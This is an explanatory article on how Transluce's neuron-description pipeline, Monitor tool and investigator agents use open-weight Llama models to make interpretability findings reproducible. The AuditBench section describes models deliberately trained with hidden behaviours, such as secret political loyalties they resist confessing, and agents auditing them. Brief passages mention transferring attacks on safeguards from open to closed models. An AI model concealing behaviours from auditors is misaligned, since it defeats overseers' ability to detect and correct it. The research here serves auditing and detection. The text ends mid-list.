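# Transluce's use of open-weight Llama models to make interpretability findings reproducible

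## Why did Transluce begin with models whose weights anyone can download?

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds AI tools for studying other AI systems. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT, launched it on 23 October 2024. They published a founding letter and presented three tools: a pipeline that writes plain-language descriptions of a model's neurons, an interface called Monitor for inspecting and editing those neurons, and investigator agents that search for prompts that produce a specified behaviour. The two neuron tools worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that Meta lets people download and run themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models at the time, but offered them only through their own services. Steinhardt and Schwettmann wanted outsiders to be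 able to repeat and dispute their results, which is hard to do with a closed model.

### Weights, neurons and activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, after each one, computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine this computation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about eight billion weights, arranged in 32 layers. Each layer contains a block called the MLP, which has 14,336 units called neurons, so the model has 458,752 neurons in all. For each token, every neuron produces one number, called its activation.

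Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, the report on Transluce's description pipeline, give the formula for neuron *i* on a text *d*:

$$\phi_i(d) = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_i^1 \cdot z)\,(w_i^2 \cdot z)$$

*z* is the list of numbers that enters the MLP at that token, and the two *w*'s are the neuron's weights. Each product is a weighted sum of the numbers in *z*. SiLU is a fixed function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Suppose the two sums are 2 and 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 1.76 × 3, or 5.3. If the second sum were −3, the activation would be about −5.3.

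The sign of a neuron's activation can carry meaning that nobody could learn from the model's replies alone. One neuron in the Llama model has its highest activations on text about the eastern Sierra and East Coast beers, and its lowest on text about Portland, Puget Sound and other parts of the Pacific Northwest.

### What each level of access allows

Someone who uses a model through a chat window sees only text. A single transcript is enough to show that a model can behave in a certain way, and Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, accept closed models for this purpose but reject them for most others. The provider may change the model without notice. Between the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. OpenAI no longer offers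 either of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison. The provider may also add a hidden prompt, a filter or a search tool, and then an outsider cannot tell which part produced the reply.

An interface that also returns token probabilities lets a researcher check how likely the model was to give other replies. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of a camper who has forgotten a pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something. If a model assigns "leaves" a higher probability than "water", this is evidence of what the model has learned about the physical world, even when its top guess is neither word. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that evaluators can also use probabilities to estimate directly how often a model succeeds at a task, rather than sampling many replies.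 Some commercial interfaces return a few probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that returns them for tokens the researcher chooses.

With the weights on their own machines, researchers can read every activation, retrain the model, and change activations while it runs, which is known as steering. They need this kind of access to test claims about what inside a model causes a behaviour. In a comment on Transluce's launch letter, a user of Monitor described asking the Llama model how many rs there are in "berry". The model answered zero. Monitor showed active groups of neurons connected with currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is short for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, the model answered two.

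A model's weights do not show how training produced them. Michaelov and colleagues call a model open-weight if its developer supplies the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code; *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as an example. Llama is not fully open. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and publishes code for running the models but not for training them. Outsiders can therefore establish what the East Coast neuron responds to, but they cannot search the training text to find out why it formed.

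### The founders' argument

Steinhardt and Schwettmann argue that companies with products to sell have a conflict of interest and so "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety". Outsiders must therefore be able to judge AI systems, using tools that other people have reason to trust. That trust depends on third parties being able to use, test and complain about the tools.

Transluce therefore planned to release its tools as open source and apply them first to open-weight models near the frontier, where anyone could vet the analysis and improve it. It would then go to the leading labs and to governments to help bring their internal assessments up to the standard of the public ones.

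The conflict of interest extends beyond the developers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the lab received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. Open weights make the funding less of a concern, because a reader who distrusts the donors can download the model and check the findings.

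It is less obvious that publishing a test makes it more trustworthy. One reader of the letter objected that the public will "Goodhart" any metric it receives, meaning that people will optimise for the score until it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. An evaluator who sells testing as a service at least knows how many attempts a lab has made. The objection seems right for a fixed list of test questions, but weaker for a tool that reads neurons, because there is no answer key to leak. Even so, a developer could in principle train a model so that a public tool finds no problems.

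Only some of Transluce's methods would work on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights are not public. The investigator agents can probe a model through its text interface, and the founders listed GPT-4o among their targets. The neuron tools need activations, so they can be used on closed models only if the labs grant access. Transluce has campaigned for such access. Its *Governance* page lists a September 2026 open letter, with more than 200 signatories, calling on every frontier company to embed independent evaluators. In November, OpenAI named Transluce as one of four such assessors.

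The plan also assumes, though the founders don't say so, that a method vetted on one model can be trusted on another. How much the vetting proves depends first on what it involves.

### Rerunning, checking and extending a result

"Reproducible" covers several kinds of work that make different demands. The "berry" repair can serve as the example.

| Grade | What an outsider does | What it requires | With the "berry" repair |
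|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Repeats the same procedure | The same weights, code, prompts and settings, and enough computing power | Ask again and suppress the same neurons |
| Check | Tests the claim by another method | Access deep enough for the other method, and a claim precise enough to fail | Suppress equally many unrelated neurons and see whether the answer changes anyway |
| Extend | Builds new work on the result | Usable data and tools from the original, and a licence that permits the new use | Use the same neurons to predict other spelling mistakes |

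Researchers can reproduce a result every time and still find that its explanation fails a check. For example, if suppressing random neurons also produced the answer "two", the rupee explanation would be wrong.

Open weights give outsiders a fixed copy of the model, which they need for a rerun and could never make themselves. The rest depends on the researchers. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten of them human-written code repositories and twenty produced by AI research agents. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. Most of the causes were mundane, such as missing packages, models that would not load and arrays of the wrong shape. In a more worrying case, a correlation reported as 0.66 came out as 0.72 on every rerun, and the original agent was found to have scored only a subset of its examples.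 Because two-thirds of the sample came from AI agents, the overall failure rate is a poor guide to how often human researchers fail, but both groups had execution errors.

Cost also matters. Choi and colleagues put the cost of their descriptions at about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole Llama model. A university group could raise that sum, but most of the people Transluce hoped would check its work could not afford to do the same for a model a hundred times larger.

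### Whether an auditor needs the weights

Casper, Kolt and colleagues had already made a general case for deep access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that queries can reveal a failure but that no finite number of them can rule one out. Their example is an auditor who suspects a model of pandering to users' politics. If the auditor can only query the model, the only evidence against pandering is conversations in which it didn't happen. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also train a classifier on them to tell whether the user has presented as conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do it, the model probably has nothing on which to base the pandering. That is better evidence, though a weak search for a classifier could miss information that is there.

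Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more value on queries. They compare query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. A crash test gives direct evidence about how the car behaves, works on any make and exposes no trade secrets. They regard query access as the minimum for an audit, and think an auditor should add whatever else the question requires. The two papers agree that queries have blind spots, but disagree about how much further access auditors should ordinarily get. That depends partly on security. Charnock and colleagues warn that white-box access raises the risk of someone reconstructing or stealing a proprietary model. This risk disappears when the developer has already published the weights. It remains a serious concern for closed models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)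 describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations today.

The best experimental evidence supports Cen and Alur more than one might expect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily admit to, such as a secret political loyalty. They then had an AI agent look for the behaviour, using different tools on different runs. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box method in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a larger set of features, helped little, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

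These behaviours were artificial, and a tool's measured benefit may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally, according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026). The result still weakens the claim that seeing inside a model improves audits. It does not weaken the founders' reason for choosing Llama, which concerned who can check the work. Sheshadri and colleagues could plant the behaviours only because they had weights to retrain, and anyone who doubts their ranking of the tools can download the 56 models and repeat the comparison.

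### Whether a method vetted on Llama works elsewhere

Some results from open models carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. Explanations are harder to transfer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists whether methods and conclusions transfer between kinds of model as an open question, and Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model should hold for another.

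Trott tested a simple case using four sizes of Pythia, a family of small, fully open models, with nine training runs of each size that differed in their random starting point. In each run he looked for attention heads (components that draw information from earlier tokens) that draw mainly on the token just before. These heads emerged at about the same stage of training in every size, after roughly two billion tokens, but their position inside the network varied a good deal more. This suggests that a catalogue of Llama's neurons would be little use for locating similar neurons in another model. The procedure for compiling the catalogue might still work on other models, and Transluce's plan depends only on that.

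*AuditBench* gives some reason for doubt even there. Sheshadri and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into models using either documents that described the behaviour or chat transcripts that displayed it. Among models with milder training against confessing, tools that use the model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models but made almost no difference on the transcript-trained ones. On models with tougher training against confessing, tools that had helped with the easier targets often made the agent perform worse. All of these targets were trained from the same Llama model. Because the tools' usefulness varied so much even among these models, a tool needs to be tested again on a model from another company, and if that model is closed, only the company can make the test possible.

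## How do the neuron descriptions, Monitor and the investigator agents work?

Monitor depends on the neuron descriptions because its users couldn't interpret a list of neuron numbers. The investigator agents are separate and use no neuron data, but training them requires the probabilities that Llama assigns to whole responses.

### Finding candidate descriptions

Choi and colleagues started from a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had used on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. One language model, the explainer, proposes a description of a neuron based on text that strongly activates it. Another, the simulator, tests the description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new text.

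The text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, and from ten billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Choi and colleagues cut it into excerpts of at most 95 tokens. The first 30 tokens of each excerpt were the standard opening of a Llama chat, so that the model would treat a piece of a web page as a user's message. For every neuron, they kept the excerpts that produced the highest activations and called these excerpts exemplars. They made a separate set for the most negative activations, so each neuron has two descriptions.

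The explainer sees ten to twenty exemplars at a time, with double curly brackets around the tokens on which the neuron was most active. Bills and colleagues had instead listed every token beside its activation. Choi and colleagues suspected that this broke up the text too much for a model to follow, and the brackets did produce better descriptions. Showing the explainer more solved examples made the results worse, as did asking it to reason step by step, although both are common ways to help a language model. They suggest this was probably because the candidate descriptions became too similar.

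Variety matters because the pipeline works by generating many candidates and keeping the best. Take neuron 8883 in layer 31, the last layer of the model. Its exemplars include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian sentence about data sets, an Italian sentence about black holes and a software bug report with the status "NOTABUG". The explainer offered five descriptions, shortened here, which the simulator scored:

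| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Certain technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Particular capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |

The excerpts have no common subject, but they all contain words with "ab" or its Cyrillic equivalent, such as "ABLE", "NOTABUG", the Italian *stabilito* and the Russian word for a set. The candidate description about stability probably came from focusing on the meaning of words like *stabilito*. If the explainer had stopped after one attempt, the neuron would most likely have received a vague or wrong description.

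### Scoring and selection

The simulator receives a description and an excerpt, and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each token. Given a description about deadlines and the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st", for example, it has to predict which of those tokens the neuron responds to. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

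Here *s* is the prediction at token *t*, *a* is the real activation, and the bars denote averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score near 0 means that the description is useless for predicting them. The test uses 20 new excerpts on which the neuron is highly active and five random ones. The random excerpts lower the scores of vague descriptions such as "technical terms", which would lead the simulator to predict activity in many places where the neuron has none.

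Bills and colleagues had prompted a large general-purpose model to act as the simulator. That was too slow for millions of candidates, and it required token probabilities, which ruled out most proprietary models. Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ideally they would have trained it on accurate descriptions, but identifying those required a simulator. So they trained a first version on randomly chosen candidates for about 2,100 neurons, used it to pick the best candidates for another 2,000, and trained the final version on those.

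Generating more candidate descriptions raises the best score, with diminishing returns. The average best score follows a power law, and a curve fitted to results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the scores for up to 50. To get better descriptions from the same number of attempts, Choi and colleagues used distillation, which means training a model to produce directly what another model found by searching. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidates for each description of 2,000 neurons, kept the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions like these directly from the exemplars. The original GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 attempts to match the fine-tuned model's 50.

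Transluce then ran the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on all of Llama's neurons, generating 25 candidates for each description, or about 23 million candidates in total. It then distilled again, training a Llama-3.1-8B explainer on the best-scoring descriptions of 8,000 neurons. This small open model scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. The descriptions in Transluce's database still come from GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI's service could produce them more efficiently than Transluce's own GPUs, so they depend on a model that outsiders cannot download.

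The bill was $15,951 for GPT-4o-mini and $5,174 for 2,891 GPU-hours of simulation:

$$\frac{\$15{,}951 + \$5{,}174}{458{,}752\ \text{neurons}} \approx \$0.046\ \text{per neuron}$$

This leaves out the search for exemplars, which is cheap by comparison. The search takes about 64 hours on two GPUs, according to *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, Transluce's instructions for the code, and would add roughly $230 at the same hourly price.

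### How good the descriptions are

To find out whether a person could write better descriptions, Choi and colleagues had four people describe a few neurons and chose the one who consistently scored highest, one of the paper's authors. This person spent six hours describing 100 random neurons from the same exemplars that the explainer had. They tried about three descriptions per neuron and could see the simulator's score as they revised. On excerpts that neither side had used to choose a description, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

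That comparison favours the automated descriptions, because the simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions very similar to the ones it was scoring. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with a larger Llama model that they had not fine-tuned. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones, and the automated description scored higher for 65 neurons. This advantage is small, and the pipeline had 25 attempts per neuron while the person had three. The pipeline seems to do about as well as a skilled person working quickly, for under five cents.

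Neither did especially well in absolute terms. When a description scores 0.61, the simulator's predictions account for only about 37% of the variation in the neuron's activations. Average scores also fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then recover, and in some layers the scores split into a high group and a low one. Users of the database should check a description's score before relying on it.

A high score can mislead too. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn associations between wording and activations that make no sense to people. It could then give high scores to descriptions that people find less interpretable. The comparison with the other simulator gives some reassurance, but it covered only 100 neurons, and that simulator was also a Llama model.

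The more serious limit is that the descriptions are based almost entirely on each neuron's most extreme activations. A neuron might respond most strongly to Bible verses and more weakly to numbered lists of every kind. Its exemplars would all be Bible verses, and the description "Bible verses" would score well because most of the test excerpts also have extreme activations. Choi and colleagues note that the behaviour a researcher wants to explain sometimes depends on weaker activations, which they left for future work. They also point out that the descriptions cover what a neuron responds to, not how the model computes the response or uses it afterwards.

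### How Monitor uses the descriptions

A Monitor user chats with Llama and sees which neurons were unusually active. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, worked out the details from Monitor's published code. Monitor examines every token of the conversation, including Llama's reply, and keeps each neuron's activations that fall in the highest or lowest hundred-thousandth of that neuron's distribution. It drops neurons whose descriptions the pipeline has not flagged as interesting. It then divides each activation by an extreme value for that neuron, so that neurons with generally large activations do not crowd out the rest.

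Even after this filtering, Dasdan and colleagues obtained between 35,416 and 80,809 neurons for each of their 54 prompts about moral questions. That is too many to read through, so Monitor groups the neurons by meaning. GPT-4o-mini shortens the descriptions, and a second OpenAI model converts each one into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard clustering algorithm groups descriptions with similar numbers, and GPT-4o-mini writes a title for each group. The simulator has tested the individual descriptions, but no step tests the group titles against the neurons' activations.

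A neuron can be highly active without affecting the answer, so Monitor can also rank neurons by attribution, which estimates how much each one contributed to a token the user selects. Attribution is usually closer to what a user wants to know, but it makes the descriptions' limited coverage a bigger problem. Choi and colleagues found that neurons with high attribution often have activations outside the extreme range that the descriptions cover. Monitor may then label a neuron with something it does in other texts but not in the current conversation.

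Steering lets the user test a guess. The user names a concept, Monitor finds neurons whose descriptions match it, and the user can strengthen or suppress those neurons and have Llama answer again.

Transluce's main demonstration at launch used all of these steps on a well-known mistake. Llama said 9.11 was bigger than 9.8. Monitor showed active groups of neurons with descriptions about the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. These associations might contribute to the mistake, because 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce's researchers suppressed neurons of this kind, Llama answered correctly.

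Suppressing the neurons corrected the answer, which is evidence that they influence it. A list of active neurons could not provide that evidence. The correction is weaker evidence for the Bible-verse explanation. Choi and colleagues saw "bible" neurons activate on text unrelated to the Bible. These neurons might respond to any numbering in which 11 follows 8, and Bible verses might just be the text that activates them most. Suppressing them would correct the answer in either case, so later studies of the error have had to look for other evidence.

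### How the investigator agents learn to find prompts

Monitor helps explain a behaviour that someone has already noticed. The investigator agents search for prompts that elicit a behaviour, including prompts that no user has found yet. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) describes the full method, again with Llama-3.1-8B as the main subject model.

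Getting Llama's response to a prompt is easier than finding a prompt that produces a given response. Li and colleagues therefore collect Llama's responses to a large number of ordinary prompts and train a second model, the investigator, to predict the prompt from the response. The investigator generates prompts on roughly the right subject, but most of them don't reliably produce the desired response.

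The next stage of training rewards prompts that do. For a desired response *y*, the investigator proposes several prompts *x*, and the reward for each is

$$\log p_m(y \mid x),$$

where the probability is the one that the subject model *m* assigns to the response after that prompt. Suppose one prompt gives the response a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another gives it 1 in 50. Sampling a single reply to each would probably show no difference, since neither is likely to produce the response. The probabilities show at once that the second prompt is better, and the investigator learns to prefer prompts like it. An interface that returns only text would make this stage far slower, as the researchers would have to estimate small probabilities from thousands of replies.

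When trained with rewards alone, the investigator became repetitive. It often succeeded by asking the model to repeat the desired response, which reveals nothing about the model. Li and colleagues therefore added further rounds of training that penalise the kinds of prompt found in earlier rounds. In these rounds the investigator used other approaches, such as opening with a topic heading that the response would naturally follow.

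Transluce's hallucination test used 3,600 targets based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. One target was the belief that red angers bulls. The investigator asked Llama which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and Llama replied that the cape's colour helps stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. With 25 attempts per target, the investigator succeeded on 85% of the targets. An investigator without the reward stages reached 82%, so most of the success came from learning to predict prompts from responses.

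The 85% is the share of misconceptions for which a determined search found a prompt that got Llama to support them, not the rate at which Llama hallucinates in ordinary use. The standard for success was also loose at times. For the misconception that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the prompt was a first-person story by someone who had just been bitten, and Llama's response accepted the premise, which most people would call fiction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both wrote the responses and judged whether they supported the misconception.

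Li and colleagues also used investigators to test models' safeguards, and found that prompts developed on one Llama model transferred well to a larger one but much less well to closed models.

### What outsiders can obtain

At launch, Choi and colleagues said they planned to release the explainer, the simulator and the full set of descriptions, along with code. Transluce (2024) put the first code on GitHub on 31 October, eight days later. By the summer of 2026 it had kept most of these promises:

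| Promised material | What is available |
|---|---|
| Code for generating and scoring descriptions | On GitHub, under the permissive MIT licence |
| Code for running one's own copy of Monitor | In the same GitHub repository |
| Llama explainer | Weights on Hugging Face |
| Llama simulator | Weights on Hugging Face |
| Code for training a simulator | Still listed as planned in April 2025 |
| Descriptions of all 458,752 neurons | Not on Hugging Face as of June 2026 |

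In August 2026, Transluce's front page on GitHub, *Open & Scalable Technology for Understanding AI Systems*, still described the release of Monitor's code as upcoming, directly above a link to the repository that contains it. The missing simulator code matters more than this outdated notice, because the pipeline requires the simulator and the subject model to split text into tokens in the same way. To describe neurons in a model with a different tokenizer, an outsider would have to write the simulator's training code.

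The full set of descriptions is the most important gap, since outsiders would most want to examine that result. Transluce's front page on Hugging Face lists its datasets as "None public yet", although Monitor displays the descriptions and Transluce's later circuit-tracing software fetches them from a database. Some researchers have asked for the data directly, and *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) thanks Dami Choi for sharing it. Monitor is a poor substitute for a download. Dasdan and colleagues collected their data by automating a web browser, and the service was so unstable under this load that they had to give up on repeating each prompt.

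Transluce has partly made up for this by publishing the exemplars, a 427-gigabyte download. With these and the two Llama models, an outsider can write and score new descriptions for any neuron without repeating the search for exemplars. A demonstration notebook shows the process for a single neuron. The setup still requires accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and permission to download Llama.

Outsiders have fewer resources for rerunning the investigator agents. In July 2026, Transluce listed 14 models on Hugging Face, none labelled as an investigator. The list also didn't include the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini that wrote the descriptions.

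## What have others confirmed, corrected or built on the same models?

Transluce's own researchers have built the most on its 2024 descriptions. They had the full data and knew the tools, but their agreement with their own earlier results is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. Outsiders have used Monitor on new questions, proposed a different cause for the 9.11 mistake and compared the descriptions with a rival set. No outside group seems to have published a rerun of the whole description pipeline, successful or failed.

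### Transluce's own extension: from neurons to circuits

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues, including Transluce's founders, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, studied how neurons work together to produce an answer. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of neurons and the links between them that account for a particular behaviour. Most researchers had switched from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when looking for circuits, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

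The most direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to switch it off and run the model again, but doing this for every neuron at every token would take far too long. Arora and colleagues estimated the effect instead:

$$\text{attribution}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here *v(x)* is the neuron's activation on the text *x*, and *m* is the model's score for the output being explained. The derivative is the rate at which that score changes as the activation rises. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a derivative of 0.1 gets an attribution of 0.5.

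Derivatives can mislead in a deep network because a small change may have a very different effect from a large one. An older method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several points, which is slow and still noisy. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which another group developed at the same time. It holds the model's curved functions fixed at the values they took on the given text. SiLU(2), for example, is about 2 × 0.88, and RelP treats the 0.88 as a constant. RelP also halves the credit that passes through each neuron, because a neuron multiplies two sums of the same inputs and the plain calculation would count those inputs twice. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while Arora and colleagues' version of integrated gradients needed ten.

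They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, using the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, then tested the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. They left those neurons alone and set all the others to their average activations. If *m* is now the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, then

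$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the gap is 4 in the whole model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging out only the circuit, which should remove the model's preference for the right verb.

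About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. SAE features did no better in circuits of the same size. Transluce did not train the SAEs, which came from Llama Scope, another group's public collection. Neurons also came close to SAEs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. This is good evidence that neurons can serve as the units of a circuit, though choosing between "have" and "has" in four sentence patterns is a narrow task.

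Arora and colleagues found problems with some of the 2024 descriptions. The description of one agreement neuron, number 4140 in layer 17, began "words indicating qualities or categories". After rereading the neuron's exemplars, they concluded that it responds to plural nouns in several languages. An outsider could make the same kind of correction from the exemplars Transluce has published.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

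The descriptions had a larger part in the paper's main example. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2025 that a closed Claude model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, first recalling Texas and then its capital. Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question and kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total score of the five likeliest next tokens. They removed 12 neurons that are active on almost any text, which left 257. They then read the descriptions and picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups that matched the ones Anthropic had reported:

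| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "State" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts involving capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", in one case |

The match is less impressive than it looks because the researchers already knew which groups they hoped to find and left out 234 of the 257 neurons. Some of the labels also fit loosely. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

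Steering provides better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Llama's top answer changed in the way the labels suggested for every group except "state". With the "Texas" neurons suppressed, for instance, Llama named the capital of a different state. Repeating the test on random groups of the same size from the other 234 neurons would show how much the effect depends on which neurons were chosen.

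They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 similar questions. Its 2024 description was about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Turning down this neuron alone changed Llama's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. That supports the description far better than a high simulation score could, because the score doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the output.

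*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same four people, removed the hand selection. Its program automatically groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and make the same answers more or less likely. It then describes each group, partly with the Llama explainer and simulator that Transluce had released. The researchers still chose the number of groups, which was 64 for the state-capital questions.

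ADAG recovered much the same circuit. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group that ADAG labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group labelled as the first token of a capital city made "Texas" the top answer. The two-step account therefore doesn't depend on the particular choice of 23 neurons, although the same team designed both methods.

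The researchers also applied ADAG to a prompt that an earlier automated search by Transluce had found. In it, a hurried user has five pills left over from breakfast, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Suppressing a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 88%, so these neurons seem to help Llama refuse. The original study had reported a rate of 5.5%, rather than 28%, for the same prompt and model, but it had used a different AI judge to decide which replies were harmful. Anyone trying to reproduce the rate therefore needs the judge and its instructions as well as Llama's weights.

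### What users of Monitor have shown

The user who corrected Llama's count of the rs in "berry" had been exploring for a while how to debug letter-counting errors with SAEs before succeeding with Transluce's tool. It is encouraging that someone outside Transluce could get a result this way, and the repair resembled the one for 9.11. But using the tool does not replicate Transluce's findings, and this is an anecdote about one word, with no report of what happens when someone suppresses other neurons instead.

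Dasdan and colleagues extended Transluce's work to ethics. They counted a neuron as related to ethics if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "justice" or "harm", then removed by hand 88 neurons whose descriptions used the word in an unrelated sense. Ethics-related neurons made up about 5% of those Monitor showed for each type of moral question. For versions of the trolley problem, where a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, the first such neuron typically came third in Monitor's ranking, compared with ninth for the other questions.

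Dasdan and colleagues relied on the neuron descriptions without verifying individual ones on their prompts. They also changed no activations, so they do not claim that the neurons affect Llama's moral judgements. They warn that the rankings are sensitive to how one neuron is labelled.

Their data include an accidental rerun, because two of the 54 prompts differed only in spacing and the team had collected them in separate sessions. Only six of the ten highest-ranked neurons were the same both times, and the first ethics neuron ranked fourth in one session and second in the other. Monitor ranks neurons using Llama's reply as well as the prompt, and at the setting they used, the reply varies from run to run. One pair can't show how large this variation usually is, but it gives Monitor users a reason to repeat a prompt several times before interpreting its top ten neurons.

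### A different explanation of the 9.11 mistake

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, retested Llama's well-known mistake of saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 and looked for a different cause. The mistake depended on the prompt's format. Llama always made it when the question stood between "Q:" and "A:", but always answered correctly when the same question was followed only by "Answer:".

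Sandoval then copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a successful run into a failed one. This corrected the answer, while doing the same in layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying in the other direction produced the mistake in the layout that normally worked.

This result and Monitor's account could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Monitor attributed the error to neurons associated with Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. Neurons in later layers receive the output of earlier attention heads, so changing the attention output in layer 10 could stop the "Bible" neurons from having their usual effect. Comparing the attribution of those neurons in the two layouts could test this.

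Sandoval did install Monitor from its published code and tried to correct the mistake by steering eight neurons, without success. That isn't a fair test of Transluce's explanation either. Sandoval chose neurons that were more active in the failing layout, regardless of their descriptions, whereas Transluce had chosen neurons by description and suppressed whole groups of them. Sandoval also steered by adding multiples of the difference between each neuron's activations in the two layouts, and for most of the eight that difference was close to zero.

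Sandoval's main result is 1,000 successful repairs in 1,000 trials. All the trials used the same question at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token, so each one repeated the same calculation. Together they amount to one observation, and the paper's confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% doesn't show whether the repair works for other numbers. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers. The mistake appeared in two of them, and the repair worked for one.

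The paper's boldest claim is that even-numbered heads handle the comparison and that any eight of the 16 in layer 10 are enough to repair it, while seven always fail. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- One figure gives each even-numbered head a 100% success rate when used alone, which contradicts the threshold of eight.
- Sandoval describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each. That is about 6.5 million runs, one at a time, in a reported total of four to five hours. An eight-billion-parameter model cannot run that fast on the hardware listed.
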